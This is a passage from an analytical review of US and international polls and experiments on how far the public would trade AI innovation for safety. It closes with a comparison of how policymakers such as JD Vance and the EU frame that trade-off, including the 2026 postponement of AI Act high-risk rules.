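Polls can also give very different impressions of how many people want AI to stop. Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, and 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. These results are probably compatible, because Quinnipiac's option was a temporary stop that applied only to powerful systems, and many people might see that as a strict form of slowing down.

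### Rating goals one at a time

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could rate them all as highly important. At least three in ten must have done so for both human control and innovation, since the two shares add up to about 130%. Some of these people may think control and innovation go together. Others may see a conflict but still care about both, or may never have considered the matter. More people attach high importance to control, but the ratings don't show how much innovation anyone would give up for it.

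Agree-or-disagree statements have the same limitation. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and 6% disagreed. The statement didn't suggest that an off switch might have drawbacks or be difficult to build, so respondents had little reason to disagree.

Questions about the amount of regulation don't usually mention drawbacks either. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania, 65% of adults said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that two-thirds thought the federal government was not doing enough, while 22% thought it was doing about the right amount, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Respondents could say the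 government is doing too little because they want less risk whatever the drawbacks, or because they think better rules would have none.

### Making people choose

Unlike importance ratings, a forced choice shows which of two goods people rank higher when they can't have both. But the pollster has built that conflict into the question, so the answers don't show whether respondents believe it exists. Someone who thinks safe AI will spread faster because customers will trust it may still choose "get it right even if progress is slower", and the pollster will record her as willing to sacrifice speed for safety.

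A poll's wording can also favour safety. Axios and Harris asked people to choose between getting AI right and rushing development at the risk of mistakes, which makes speed sound unappealing. Perhaps surprisingly, 37% of millennials still chose speed, compared with 26% of Generation Z and 9% of baby boomers.

People may also choose safety because they don't value speed very much. A commentary in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) points out that many users see AI as a solution in search of a problem. These users would hardly see slower progress as a loss. The ABC News poll supports this reading, since only 20% of Americans thought there was a big chance that AI would make people more productive, and 38% thought there was little or no chance. If AI became obviously useful to most people, fewer of them might accept a delay, even if they cared about safety as much as they do now.

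People's choice of a policy depends at least as much on the alternative offered as on the policy itself. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, the same voters compared three policies, two at a time. One was a ban that would make it illegal to build more powerful systems until research had proved them safe.

| Pair offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
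| Mandatory safeguards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Mandatory safeguards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Voters' support for nearly the same ban on more powerful AI was 63% in one pair and 21% in another. Campaigners on either side could truthfully cite the figure that suits them, but neither figure alone is a good measure of support for a ban. The table suggests that most voters want some regulation and prefer safeguards to a ban when safeguards are an option.

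The question behind the 78% to 8% result contains no argument against safeguards, although the AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached". The full wording, given in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), describes safeguards that would prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons, and an alternative in which users bear all responsibility for illegal activity.

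When the institute did include objections, support was lower. After reading that a formal safety review could create red tape and slow innovation, 65% supported it and 19% opposed it. After reading that government testing could slow down American AI development, 59% supported it and 23% opposed it. These are different policies in a different question format, so the objections may account for only part of the drop. Even so, the lower figures are a better guide to how the public would react in a political debate, where opponents would raise these objections.

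### "Even if it slows innovation"

Change Research and Quinnipiac both asked about safety "even if" it slowed AI down, but they got quite different results.

| | Change Research, March 2025 | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measure | Strict government rules to make AI safe and fair | Independent safety standards for companies |
| Stated cost | Slower innovation | Slower AI development |
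| Alternative | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if risk increases | Opposing the standards |
| For the safety measure | 62% | 86% |
| Against it | 20% | 9% |

Several differences could explain the 24-point gap. "Strict rules" from the government sound more burdensome than "independent" standards. Change Research described an attractive alternative, while Quinnipiac's respondents could only say no. The polls were also eighteen months apart, and Quinnipiac's came soon after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. The results therefore can't show how much opinion changed over that period.

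They also can't show the effect of the "even if" clause, since neither pollster reports asking some respondents the same question without it. Quinnipiac's question mentions a drawback and got 86%, while Annenberg's mentions none and got 65%, but comparing them doesn't isolate the clause's effect because the questions ask for different things. People need some idea of what the government has already done to say that it has done too little, but they can support a safety standard without knowing that.

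The clause also mentions a downside without specifying how large it is. In a made-up population of 100 people, 86 would accept some delay and 14 would accept none.

| Longest delay they would accept | People |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| One month | 30 |
| One year | 30 |
| Five years | 26 |

Suppose a pollster asked 100 people whether they supported safety standards even if these slowed AI down, and 86 said yes. If the standards delayed new systems by six months, 56 of the 100 would still support them, and if the delay were two years, only 26 would. The first question would produce the same 86% if all 86 supporters would accept a five-year delay, or if none would accept more than a month. A government that wants to know how strict a rule the public would tolerate needs questions that specify amounts, like the length of a delay. Conjoint experiments, such as one run in seven countries, are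 better suited to this.

### When the question mentions China

In a December 2025 Fox News question, about 20% chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In May 2026, 19% chose promoting innovation over protecting the public, in an option that didn't mention China. The similar shares might suggest that mentioning China makes no difference, but they don't establish it.

The age gap reversed between the two questions, however. Voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to favour caution in the question that mentioned China, but much less likely to put protecting the public first in the question that did not (66%, compared with 88% of the older group). This may be because competition with China appeals to older voters and innovation to younger ones. That would fit Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), in which 56%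 of people aged 65 and over said it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI, compared with 26% of those under 30. If so, mentioning China could have changed who chose speed without changing how many did. But the two questions also differed in other ways. For instance, "public interests" can include jobs and privacy, and may not mean the same thing to voters as a "careful approach".

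A pair of questions from June 2024 suggests a large effect instead. TIME reported that, in an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 people, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. When the fast option was to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage over Beijing, 50% of voters chose the cautious option and 23% chose the fast one. But the cautious option had also changed, to using America's lead to prevent *any* country from building a powerful AI system. Someone might want American companies to be careful without wanting the US to control what other countries build, so the fall from 75% to 50% may have little to do with China.

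Competition with other countries can appear on either side of the choice. In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute presented staying ahead of foreign competitors as a reason to help companies develop AI quickly, and 19% chose that approach over safety review. Another question included "maintaining America's strategic advantage" in the more restrictive option, along with keeping powerful AI from America's enemies. 71% chose that option, and 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate.

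At least 40% of voters must have chosen both safety review and America's strategic advantage. In Change Research's poll, 65% thought that trying to preserve America's lead over China was worthwhile and 62% wanted strict rules even if innovation slowed, so at least 27% must have held both views. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the US must develop it faster than China.

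These views can be consistent. A person may want both countries to slow down with the US still ahead, or may think American companies could be more careful without losing their lead. The second explanation is less likely to apply to the 36% of Americans who told Pew that China is already more advanced in AI, three times as many as said the US is. The polls don't show how many people have thought through how slowing down would affect the race.

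A pollster could measure the effect of mentioning China by adding "to stay ahead of China" to the fast option for a random half of respondents. None of these pollsters reports doing this.

### Who pays for the polls

The AI Policy Institute is not a neutral sponsor. It describes its research as independent, but TIME noted that it advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. The institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) presents its polling alongside a statement from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network that "we need AI legislation now".

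Its results are still no more favourable to safety than those of polls by news organisations. Among voters who picked a side, 78% chose safety review over speed, slightly below the share for caution in the Fox News polls. The sponsor's influence is easier to see in what the institute asks and which results it puts first. Several questions mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or nuclear attacks. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, they had read about such attacks more than once before choosing between safeguards and no regulation. The report's bottom line cites the 86% support for an off switch, which comes from one of the questions that mentioned no trade-off.

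Another advocacy group, Demand Progress, did something similar in September 2025. The published results of its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) list a question about whether AI could be used in dangerous ways, such as developing nuclear weapons or blackmailing users, just before one about whether companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. Respondents who have just been thinking about nuclear weapons are unlikely to worry much about a delayed product.

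Sponsors can also change the meaning of a result when they summarise it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, listed the December Fox News poll in a memo under a heading that 80% of voters "Say Go Slow on AI Development", and Fox News used "go slow" in its own headline. But the voters chose a *careful* approach, and some of them may have thought that companies could be more careful without being slower, a belief that "go slow" leaves out.

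No AI company sponsored any of the polls in the first table, and polls sponsored by AI companies or opponents of regulation would be a useful comparison. The nearest contrast is a think tank's poll, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, which found that 42% of voters thought AI would be more helpful and 39% thought it would be more harmful. This is much more favourable than Quinnipiac's finding that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. But it is fairly close to the ABC News poll, in which 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, though 57% thought it was bad for society. Because results differ this much between similar questions, one can't attribute the think tank's result to its politics.

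How pollsters recruit respondents may also matter. The AI Policy Institute used web panels that people sign up for, while AP-NORC and ABC News used panels recruited by random sampling. The institute found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the ABC News poll, younger adults were more negative: 65% of those under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The questions differ, but young people who join web panels may also be unusually comfortable with technology. The institute's 4.2-point margin of error doesn't cover that kind of bias.

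### Other countries, and the question nobody asks

Evidence from outside the US is older and mostly about regulation in general. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September 2023, 60% of people in Britain thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI and 3% thought it was doing too much. It also cites an international survey from October 2022 in which 71% of people disagreed that "AI regulation is not needed". A tendency to agree with statements can't have inflated that figure, since supporters of regulation had to disagree. But neither question mentioned speed or any other trade-off.

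People in other countries may not choose as Americans do. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the US and Britain. Optimists might see more to lose from a delay, and they might also be more confident that AI will be safe without one.

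None of the polls discussed here appears to include a direct question about whether safety and progress conflict. A pollster could ask, "If the government required safety tests for advanced AI, would American companies make progress faster, more slowly or at about the same speed?" The pollster could also ask whether AI systems are likely to become safer, less safe or neither as they become more capable. Respondents should answer both questions before seeing any that imply safety slows AI down. Researchers could then see how many of the people who choose safety over speed think they are giving something up.

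## Experiments on how much people would give up for safety

Participants in experiments on AI often favour safety, but by smaller margins than poll respondents do. Few of the experiments state how much anyone would gain or lose, so the results rarely show how much participants would give up for safety.

### Choosing between pairs of proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person compared nine pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. One pair might look like this:

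| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: to strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | government authorities | technology firms |
| Where the rules apply | national level | international level |

Respondents chose the proposal they preferred and rated each one from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). A single choice is hard to interpret, because somebody who chose Proposal 1 may have wanted safety or may just distrust technology firms. The features varied at random across 256,302 proposals, so safety proposals were as likely as innovation proposals to put governments in charge, and differences in the other features cancel out.

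A marginal mean is the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose, regardless of the proposals' other features. It was about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation, a gap of 12 points. Respondents also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points each.

The 12-point gap understates how often people preferred safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. People had to choose one proposal from every pair, so they chose exactly half of the proposals in those pairs, which pulls both marginal means towards 50%. Dividing the gap (12.5 points before rounding) by 0.57, the share of pairs in which the purposes differed, corrects for this and gives about 22 points. People therefore chose safety roughly 61% of the time when the other proposal was for innovation.

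The same calculation gives 65% for the US, compared with more than 75% of those who picked a side in two-option polls. Random answers may explain some of the difference, since they pull every share towards 50%. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and people chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time. However, preferences were only slightly stronger among those who passed the check. Wording may matter more, since "technological innovation" sounds more attractive than moving fast and making mistakes. Respondents had also just read a short summary of AI's benefits and risks in the relevant field.

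### Differences between countries and uses

The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US. The table shows the gap between the two marginal means, the share choosing safety when the purposes differed (as implied by that gap), and the average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Safety gap (points) | Implied share choosing safety | Support for regulation |
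|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 22.2 | 69% | 5.54 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% | 5.30 |
| US | 16.8 | 65% | 5.40 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% | 5.07 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% | 5.28 |
| India | 3.0 | 53% | 4.77 |
| China | 1.3 | 51% | 5.59 |

The Chinese gap was not statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg mention only China in their main text, but they report in their supplement that the Indian gap also fell just short of significance. Both gaps become significant without the survey weights, which correct for underrepresented groups. In India, the weights made some people with little education count as much as 17 average respondents, which makes the Indian estimate much less precise.

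Chinese respondents supported regulation more than respondents in any other country, but their support barely depended on whether it promoted safety or innovation. Careless answering probably does not explain this, because they favoured government over technology firms by about 10 points, the largest such gap in any country. It may have mattered more in India, where more than half of respondents failed the attention check.

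Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may want technology to bring growth, since both countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of economic development. Two countries are too few to test this. Alternatively, people in China may see less danger in AI. They were the most likely to call AI an opportunity, and across the whole sample, people who saw AI that way had a weaker preference for safety.

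The gap varied little between uses of AI. It was 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare, even though respondents had read about job losses in the workplace case and missile systems with little human oversight in the warfare case. They may have been applying a general preference for safety without considering how much harm the rules would prevent in each field.

### Perceived risk and social position

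People preferred safety more strongly if they thought AI was more of a risk than an opportunity, found its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. They may have chosen safety because they wanted protection from what they feared, but these beliefs weren't randomly assigned, and general caution might lead someone both to see more risk in AI and to choose safety. Neither left-right ideology nor knowledge of AI, measured by three factual questions, made a clear difference.

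Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 people they call the elite, who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The gap in favour of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elite. If the officials and managers who make decisions about AI resemble this group, they may want safety less strongly than the public does.

That comparison was exploratory and may partly reflect where the respondents lived. India and China had the largest shares of highly educated and high-income respondents, and the weakest preferences for safety. A group selected for education and income therefore tends to include more Indian and Chinese respondents, and the published description of the test includes no mention of adjusting for country. Repeating the comparison within each country would show how much of the 8.5-point difference remains.

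### No price for safety

Like the poll questions, the proposals didn't state how much innovation people would lose by choosing safety, or how much harm they would avoid. The 12-point gap therefore shows which option people preferred, but not how much innovation they would give up for safety. The gap was larger among Britons than Brazilians, but Britons wouldn't necessarily accept a longer delay.

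The ratings suggest that most people don't want to stop innovation. Innovation proposals averaged about 4.5 out of 7 and safety proposals about 4.7, both above the neutral midpoint of 4.

The experiment's average effects do imply that people would accept two less popular arrangements for governing AI, rules written by technology firms and rules that are only national, to get a proposal aimed at safety. They would choose a safety proposal with both of these arrangements 53% of the time, and an innovation proposal with international rules written by governments 47% of the time.

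### Faster welfare decisions with more mistakes

To measure how much of one thing people would give up for another, researchers have to specify amounts of both. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, did this for AI systems that decide who gets welfare benefits. The systems would work faster than public servants but wrongly reject more applicants.

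In the first two of the three studies, participants read about one AI system at a time and rated whether they would prefer it or a public servant to handle an application, from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the third, they chose between two AI systems. About half the participants answered for themselves. Among the rest, claimants had to imagine how non-claimants would answer, and non-claimants had to imagine how claimants would.

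| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Answering for themselves | 506 | 739 | 402 |
| Welfare claimants in the sample | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Wait with a public servant | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Time saved by AI | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks | 0% to 50% |
| Extra false rejections | 5% to 30% | 0% to 20% | 0% to 50% |
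| Extra false rejections people would accept | 2.4 points per week saved | 5 points per week saved | 0.2 points per 1% of the wait saved |

The exchange rate is the effect of saving one week divided by the effect of one extra point of false rejections. Suppose each week saved raises the average preference for AI by 1.2 points on the 100-point scale, and each extra point of false rejections lowers it by 0.5. Then 2.4 more points of false rejections would cancel the benefit of saving one week. Dong and colleagues found this rate in their first American sample.

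Britons seem twice as willing as Americans to trade accuracy for speed, probably more because the questions differed than because the countries do. Saving a week cut the British wait by a quarter but the American wait by only an eighth. In all three studies, people would accept about 0.2 points of extra false rejections for each 1% of time saved. The close match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that people respond more to the proportion of time saved than to the number of weeks.

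The rates are hard to interpret because "5% more false rejections" is ambiguous. If public servants wrongly reject 30% of eligible applicants, the figure Dong and colleagues used in their third study, an AI that makes 2.4% more false rejections would wrongly reject another 24 of every 1,000 eligible applicants if the 2.4% means percentage points, but only about 7 more if it means 2.4% of the public servants' errors.

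The exchange rate also doesn't measure whether people want AI to make these decisions at all. When an AI system was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, British participants still slightly preferred the public servants (an average of 45.4, where 50 is neutral). Some British participants read that claimants could appeal to a human. They generally believed it, but this information had no significant effect on their preferences, which is surprising because an appeal should make a mistake less harmful.

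The rate of 2.4 points per week is not a sound basis for estimating how long the public would wait for safer AI in general. Accuracy is only one part of safety, and how people weigh a false rejection, which is a failure of reliability, is weak evidence of how they would weigh misuse or a system with harmful aims. Officials can correct a wrong decision about benefits, while a severe loss of control over AI might be irreversible. Speed also protects people in this case, because a family without money suffers while it waits.

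### Claimants and everyone else

People who claim benefits were less willing than those who don't to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the first American study and 5.7 points in the British one.

In the third study, non-claimants would accept 0.3 points of extra false rejections for each 1% of time saved, and claimants only 0.2. This seems to be because claimants care less about speed, not because they worry more about mistakes. They gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and accuracy about 9% less. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise.

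Non-claimants also misjudged claimants, overestimating their willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the first American study and by 4.2 points in the British one, even though Dong and colleagues paid the British non-claimants for accurate guesses. British claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by only 0.9 points, which was not significant. American claimants were off by 4.8 points, so the evidence that claimants guessed more accurately than non-claimants is clearer in Britain.

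Similar differences could affect surveys about AI safety. If most respondents would benefit from faster AI and only a few would suffer from its mistakes, the average rate of exchange will mainly reflect the majority's preferences. The majority may not correct for this by trying to imagine what the others want.

### Safety against helpfulness and other values

People may also have to choose between safety and other values when they use an AI assistant. For *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,789 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,649. Participants read ten scenarios, one for each pair of safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy (letting users decide for themselves) and equity (treating groups fairly). In each scenario, they chose which of two possible assistant responses they thought was better.

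In the scenario that set safety against helpfulness, a user who has lost access to a psychiatrist asks how to come off an antidepressant. The assistant can explain the dangers and suggest affordable care, or it can give the standard tapering schedule with warnings. The table shows the results for the four pairs that included safety.

| Safety against | Scenario | Chose safety | Switched when the order changed |
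|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Stopping an antidepressant without a doctor | 57.3% | 19.8% |
| Honesty | Evidence that a drug company may have hidden side effects | 46.8% | 18.9% |
| Autonomy | Designing a drone that carries heavy loads over long distances | 45.2% | 21.5% |
| Equity | A loan system that rejects more people from poorer areas | 57.5% | 17.5% |

Safety won two of the four comparisons and lost two, all by modest margins. When Mitic and colleagues ranked each person's values by how often each value won, safety still came first for more people (32.6%) than any other value.

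Participants saw every scenario twice, often with the two responses in reverse order, and the percentages for safety leave out those who switched. On average, people made the same choice both times in 79% of pairs, though the published figures for the ten scenarios average nearly 82%. People who guess will make the same choice twice about half the time. If all the switching came from guesses, around 40% of the answers were guesses, and half of those look consistent even though they reflect no firm preference.

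Switching seems to have come more from indecision than from carelessness. The same participants spent an average of 9 seconds longer on pairs where they switched than on pairs where they didn't, and careless people would probably have hurried through both.

Most people did not have a fixed ranking of the values either. Among the 504 participants who were consistent on all ten pairs, only 22.6% made choices that fitted a single ranking, compared with 11.7% expected from random choices. The others had at least one cycle in their choices, such as putting safety above helpfulness, helpfulness above autonomy, and autonomy above safety. How much people would give up for safety therefore seems to depend on the case, and it is doubtful that a better survey would find a single amount.

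Each pair of values had only one scenario, so it is difficult to tell how much the results depend on the values themselves. The 57.3% for safety over helpfulness may reflect opinions about antidepressants. The options also don't isolate the values very well. One argument for giving the schedule was that the user might otherwise stop suddenly, which would be more dangerous, so a participant could choose the "helpful" response for the sake of safety. In the loan scenario, safety meant protecting borrowers from debts they might not be able to repay, which is quite far from most people's idea of AI safety.

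The scenarios describe costs in words, such as a user who leaves without the schedule he asked for. That may help explain why safety got less support here than in polls that mention only slower innovation, although the choices are too different to compare directly.

### The arms-race experiment of 2019

An older experiment tested whether information about risks and rivals changes what people would give up. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 as part of a report on American attitudes to AI, describes the results. All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

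- The US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this might make the race worse. The second was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

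On average, people weakly agreed with both more military investment and cooperation. The correlation between their answers was only −0.05, so people's views on investment predicted almost nothing about their views on cooperation. Of those who supported cooperation, 29% also supported more military investment. Many respondents evidently didn't see the two as alternatives, although each statement mentioned a drawback.

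Only the article with Musk's warning clearly changed people's views. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and its readers were more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives. The article about staying ahead of China had little effect, perhaps because people had already read about a race with China.

It is unclear why Musk's warning worked when Hawking's did not, since both articles mentioned the risk of a catastrophic war. Hawking's appeal to common humanity may have distracted readers from the danger, or the difference may be due to chance. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that information about risk makes people more willing to give something up.

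GovAI concludes that anyone warning of the dangers of an arms race needs to explain the trade-offs between policies. That may be right, but none of the three articles tested this. A proper test would compare the answers of people randomly assigned to read that military investment makes cooperation harder with those of people who read only about the danger. The results also date from before most people had used a chatbot, and they concern military rivalry more than the safety of AI systems.

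### Measuring the cost that people assume

The four experiments answer different questions, and only the welfare studies varied the amount of safety lost and the amount of speed gained.

| | States how much safety changes | States how much of something else changes | Checks whether people repeat their choice | Varies what people read about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgren and Tallberg | No | No | No | No |
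| Dong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mitic and colleagues | In words only | In words only | Yes | No |
| GovAI | No | No | No | Yes |

Researchers could adapt the welfare design to policies on AI development. If an extra year of delay made people 5 percentage points less likely to choose a policy, and cutting the chance of an accident by one percentage point made them 10 percentage points more likely to choose it, they would accept two years of delay to cut the risk by one percentage point. The experiment would also have to test whether this rate changes when the accident is a catastrophe, because people may then refuse to trade at all.

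None of the four teams told respondents that safety would require no sacrifice, and nobody appears to have run an experiment about AI development that did. Such an experiment could reveal how much sacrifice people assume when a question doesn't mention any. Suppose 85% support a safety rule when told it causes no delay, 55% when told it causes a year's delay, and 70% when told nothing about delay. 70% is halfway between the other two figures, so if support falls steadily as the delay grows, people told nothing about delay are answering, on average, as if the rule would cause a delay of about six months.

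This would measure belief in a trade-off without asking about it directly, but only if people accepted what they read. Dong and colleagues checked whether their British participants believed that claimants could appeal, and this experiment would need a similar check. If people doubted that the rule would cause no delay, support in that group might be below 85%, and researchers would underestimate the delay that people normally assume.

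## How policymakers describe the relation between safety and innovation

Politicians describe the relation between AI safety and innovation in three main ways. Some say that safety helps innovation because people use technology they trust. Others say that safety rules slow companies down and make them less competitive. Still others say that keeping ahead of rival countries is itself a way to stay safe.

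Policymakers' views on safety and innovation are not quite beliefs about whether AI capability and safety move together. "Innovation" can mean new products, more investment or wider use of existing systems, and a country can have all of these without more capable models. "Safety" often means rules that are supposed to make AI safer, whether or not they do. A minister could think that careful engineering makes AI more useful and still oppose a safety law because she expects it to add paperwork without making AI safer.

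### Trust and adoption

The argument from trust is that safety measures make AI less harmful, people notice this and trust AI more, they then use it more, and the extra sales pay for further innovation.

Official texts usually state that safety and innovation support each other without explaining why. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". That commits them to little, since conflicting goals are also inter-related. The declaration calls for trustworthy AI but does not argue that trust leads people to adopt it.

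The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, describes the Act's aims as promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Its measures are meant to give companies, customers and the public more confidence that advanced AI operates safely, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

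The best argument for this position is that buyers often can't judge safety for themselves. A hospital buying an AI system to read scans may be unable to tell a safe one from a dangerous one. So a developer that spends more on safety can't charge more for it, and a cautious hospital may buy nothing. If an audit they both trust identifies the safe system, the careful developer makes a sale and the hospital gets a useful tool.

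The main objection is that people can trust an AI that isn't safe. Myers and Everett's participants trusted a more intelligent AI more, although they had read nothing about its safety, so a company might win trust just by advertising capability. The argument also works poorly for harm to people other than the customer, because customers have little reason to pay to prevent it.

### The cost of rules

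The best-known statement of the second position is US Vice President JD Vance's speech at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (transcript in Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He also said that the AI future will not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

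Vance argued that restricting AI would unfairly benefit the companies that already dominate it. He said that small firms face endless legal costs under the EU's data protection law, and that some have blocked European users as a result. He also credited America's "open regulatory environment" with encouraging investment. VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI* quotes him as saying that overregulation could deter innovators from taking necessary risks.

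President Trump similarly said in September 2026, on the day he signed the accord, that the US should not "stifle" AI with restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

The argument about small firms is the most convincing part of this position, because many compliance costs don't depend on a firm's size. Suppose complying with a law costs every developer $500,000 a year. A firm with $1 million in revenue would spend half its revenue on compliance, while a firm with $1 billion would spend 0.05%. A safety law could therefore protect large companies from competition even if nobody intended it to.

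Vance's argument about investment is weaker. He expected the US to receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion in global AI spending forecast for 2028, but this doesn't show that light regulation would be the reason. Earlier in the speech he listed other American strengths, including advanced chip design and leading algorithms, which could also attract investors under stricter rules.

It is also hard to disagree with a warning about *excessive* regulation, since "excessive" means more than there should be, but people disagree about which rules are excessive. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes Vance as saying that his approach "doesn't mean" that all safety concerns "go out the window". Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, praised the speech but supported some rules, as long as they were based on risk and relied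 mainly on existing laws.

The main objection to this position is that it considers only the burden of preventing harm and leaves out the damage harm would do. Unsafe behaviour can delay a product even without regulators' involvement, as when OpenAI shelved a model that had failed internal tests. An accident could delay a whole industry if governments responded with stricter rules than those that would have prevented the accident.

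### Staying ahead of rivals

The third position is that, since somebody will build very powerful AI, it matters who does so first. In Paris, Vance said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that his administration would block such efforts, according to The American Bazaar. He also promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the US with American chips. He presented hostile governments' use of AI as a danger and American leadership as part of the answer, though he didn't say outright that being ahead is a form of safety.

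In this argument, safety mostly means protection from misuse by other states. Little of it concerns whether American systems make mistakes or have harmful aims of their own.

A lead can still help with those problems because it gives the leader time. A country twelve months ahead of its rival can spend six months testing a new system and still be first to use it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of competing states also gives the position some support, since in it a moderately hostile rival that stays behind does not use the risky technology.

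The main objection is that a lead makes anyone safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. A government that sees every lost month as a threat to national security will find it hard to spend six months on testing. Theft is also a problem, because if a rival can steal the leader's best model, making that model more capable makes the rival more capable too. That is a good reason to guard models closely, which is one of the few safety measures that supporters of all three positions should be able to accept.

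### The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules

In 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act, which sets duties for developers and users of "high-risk" systems. The decision shows how officials can act on the second position while denying that they are giving up any safety. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Examples | Original date | New date |
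|---|---|---|---|
| Those in sensitive uses | Recruitment, credit assessment, law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Those in products that already have EU safety rules | Medical devices, machinery, toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have applied.

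TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, as saying that the delay was "not about backing down from the rules". She said companies should have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. Similarly, according to the regulation, standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The regulation also says that helping companies that face overlapping rules is essential to "enhance competitiveness and innovation".

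Officials therefore expected lower costs and clearer rules, and the regulation says repeatedly that the level of protection will not fall. For example, it says that a simpler procedure for registering certain AI systems would "strike a better balance without undermining the protection" in the Act. Striking a balance usually means giving up some of one thing for another, but the regulation says this change would not weaken protection.

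Both halves of the sentence can be true if the old procedure was wasteful. If a company spends two weeks filling in a form that no regulator reads, dropping the form saves time without making anyone less safe. Safety and speed trade off only once such waste is gone. This is a reasonable defence of simpler registration.

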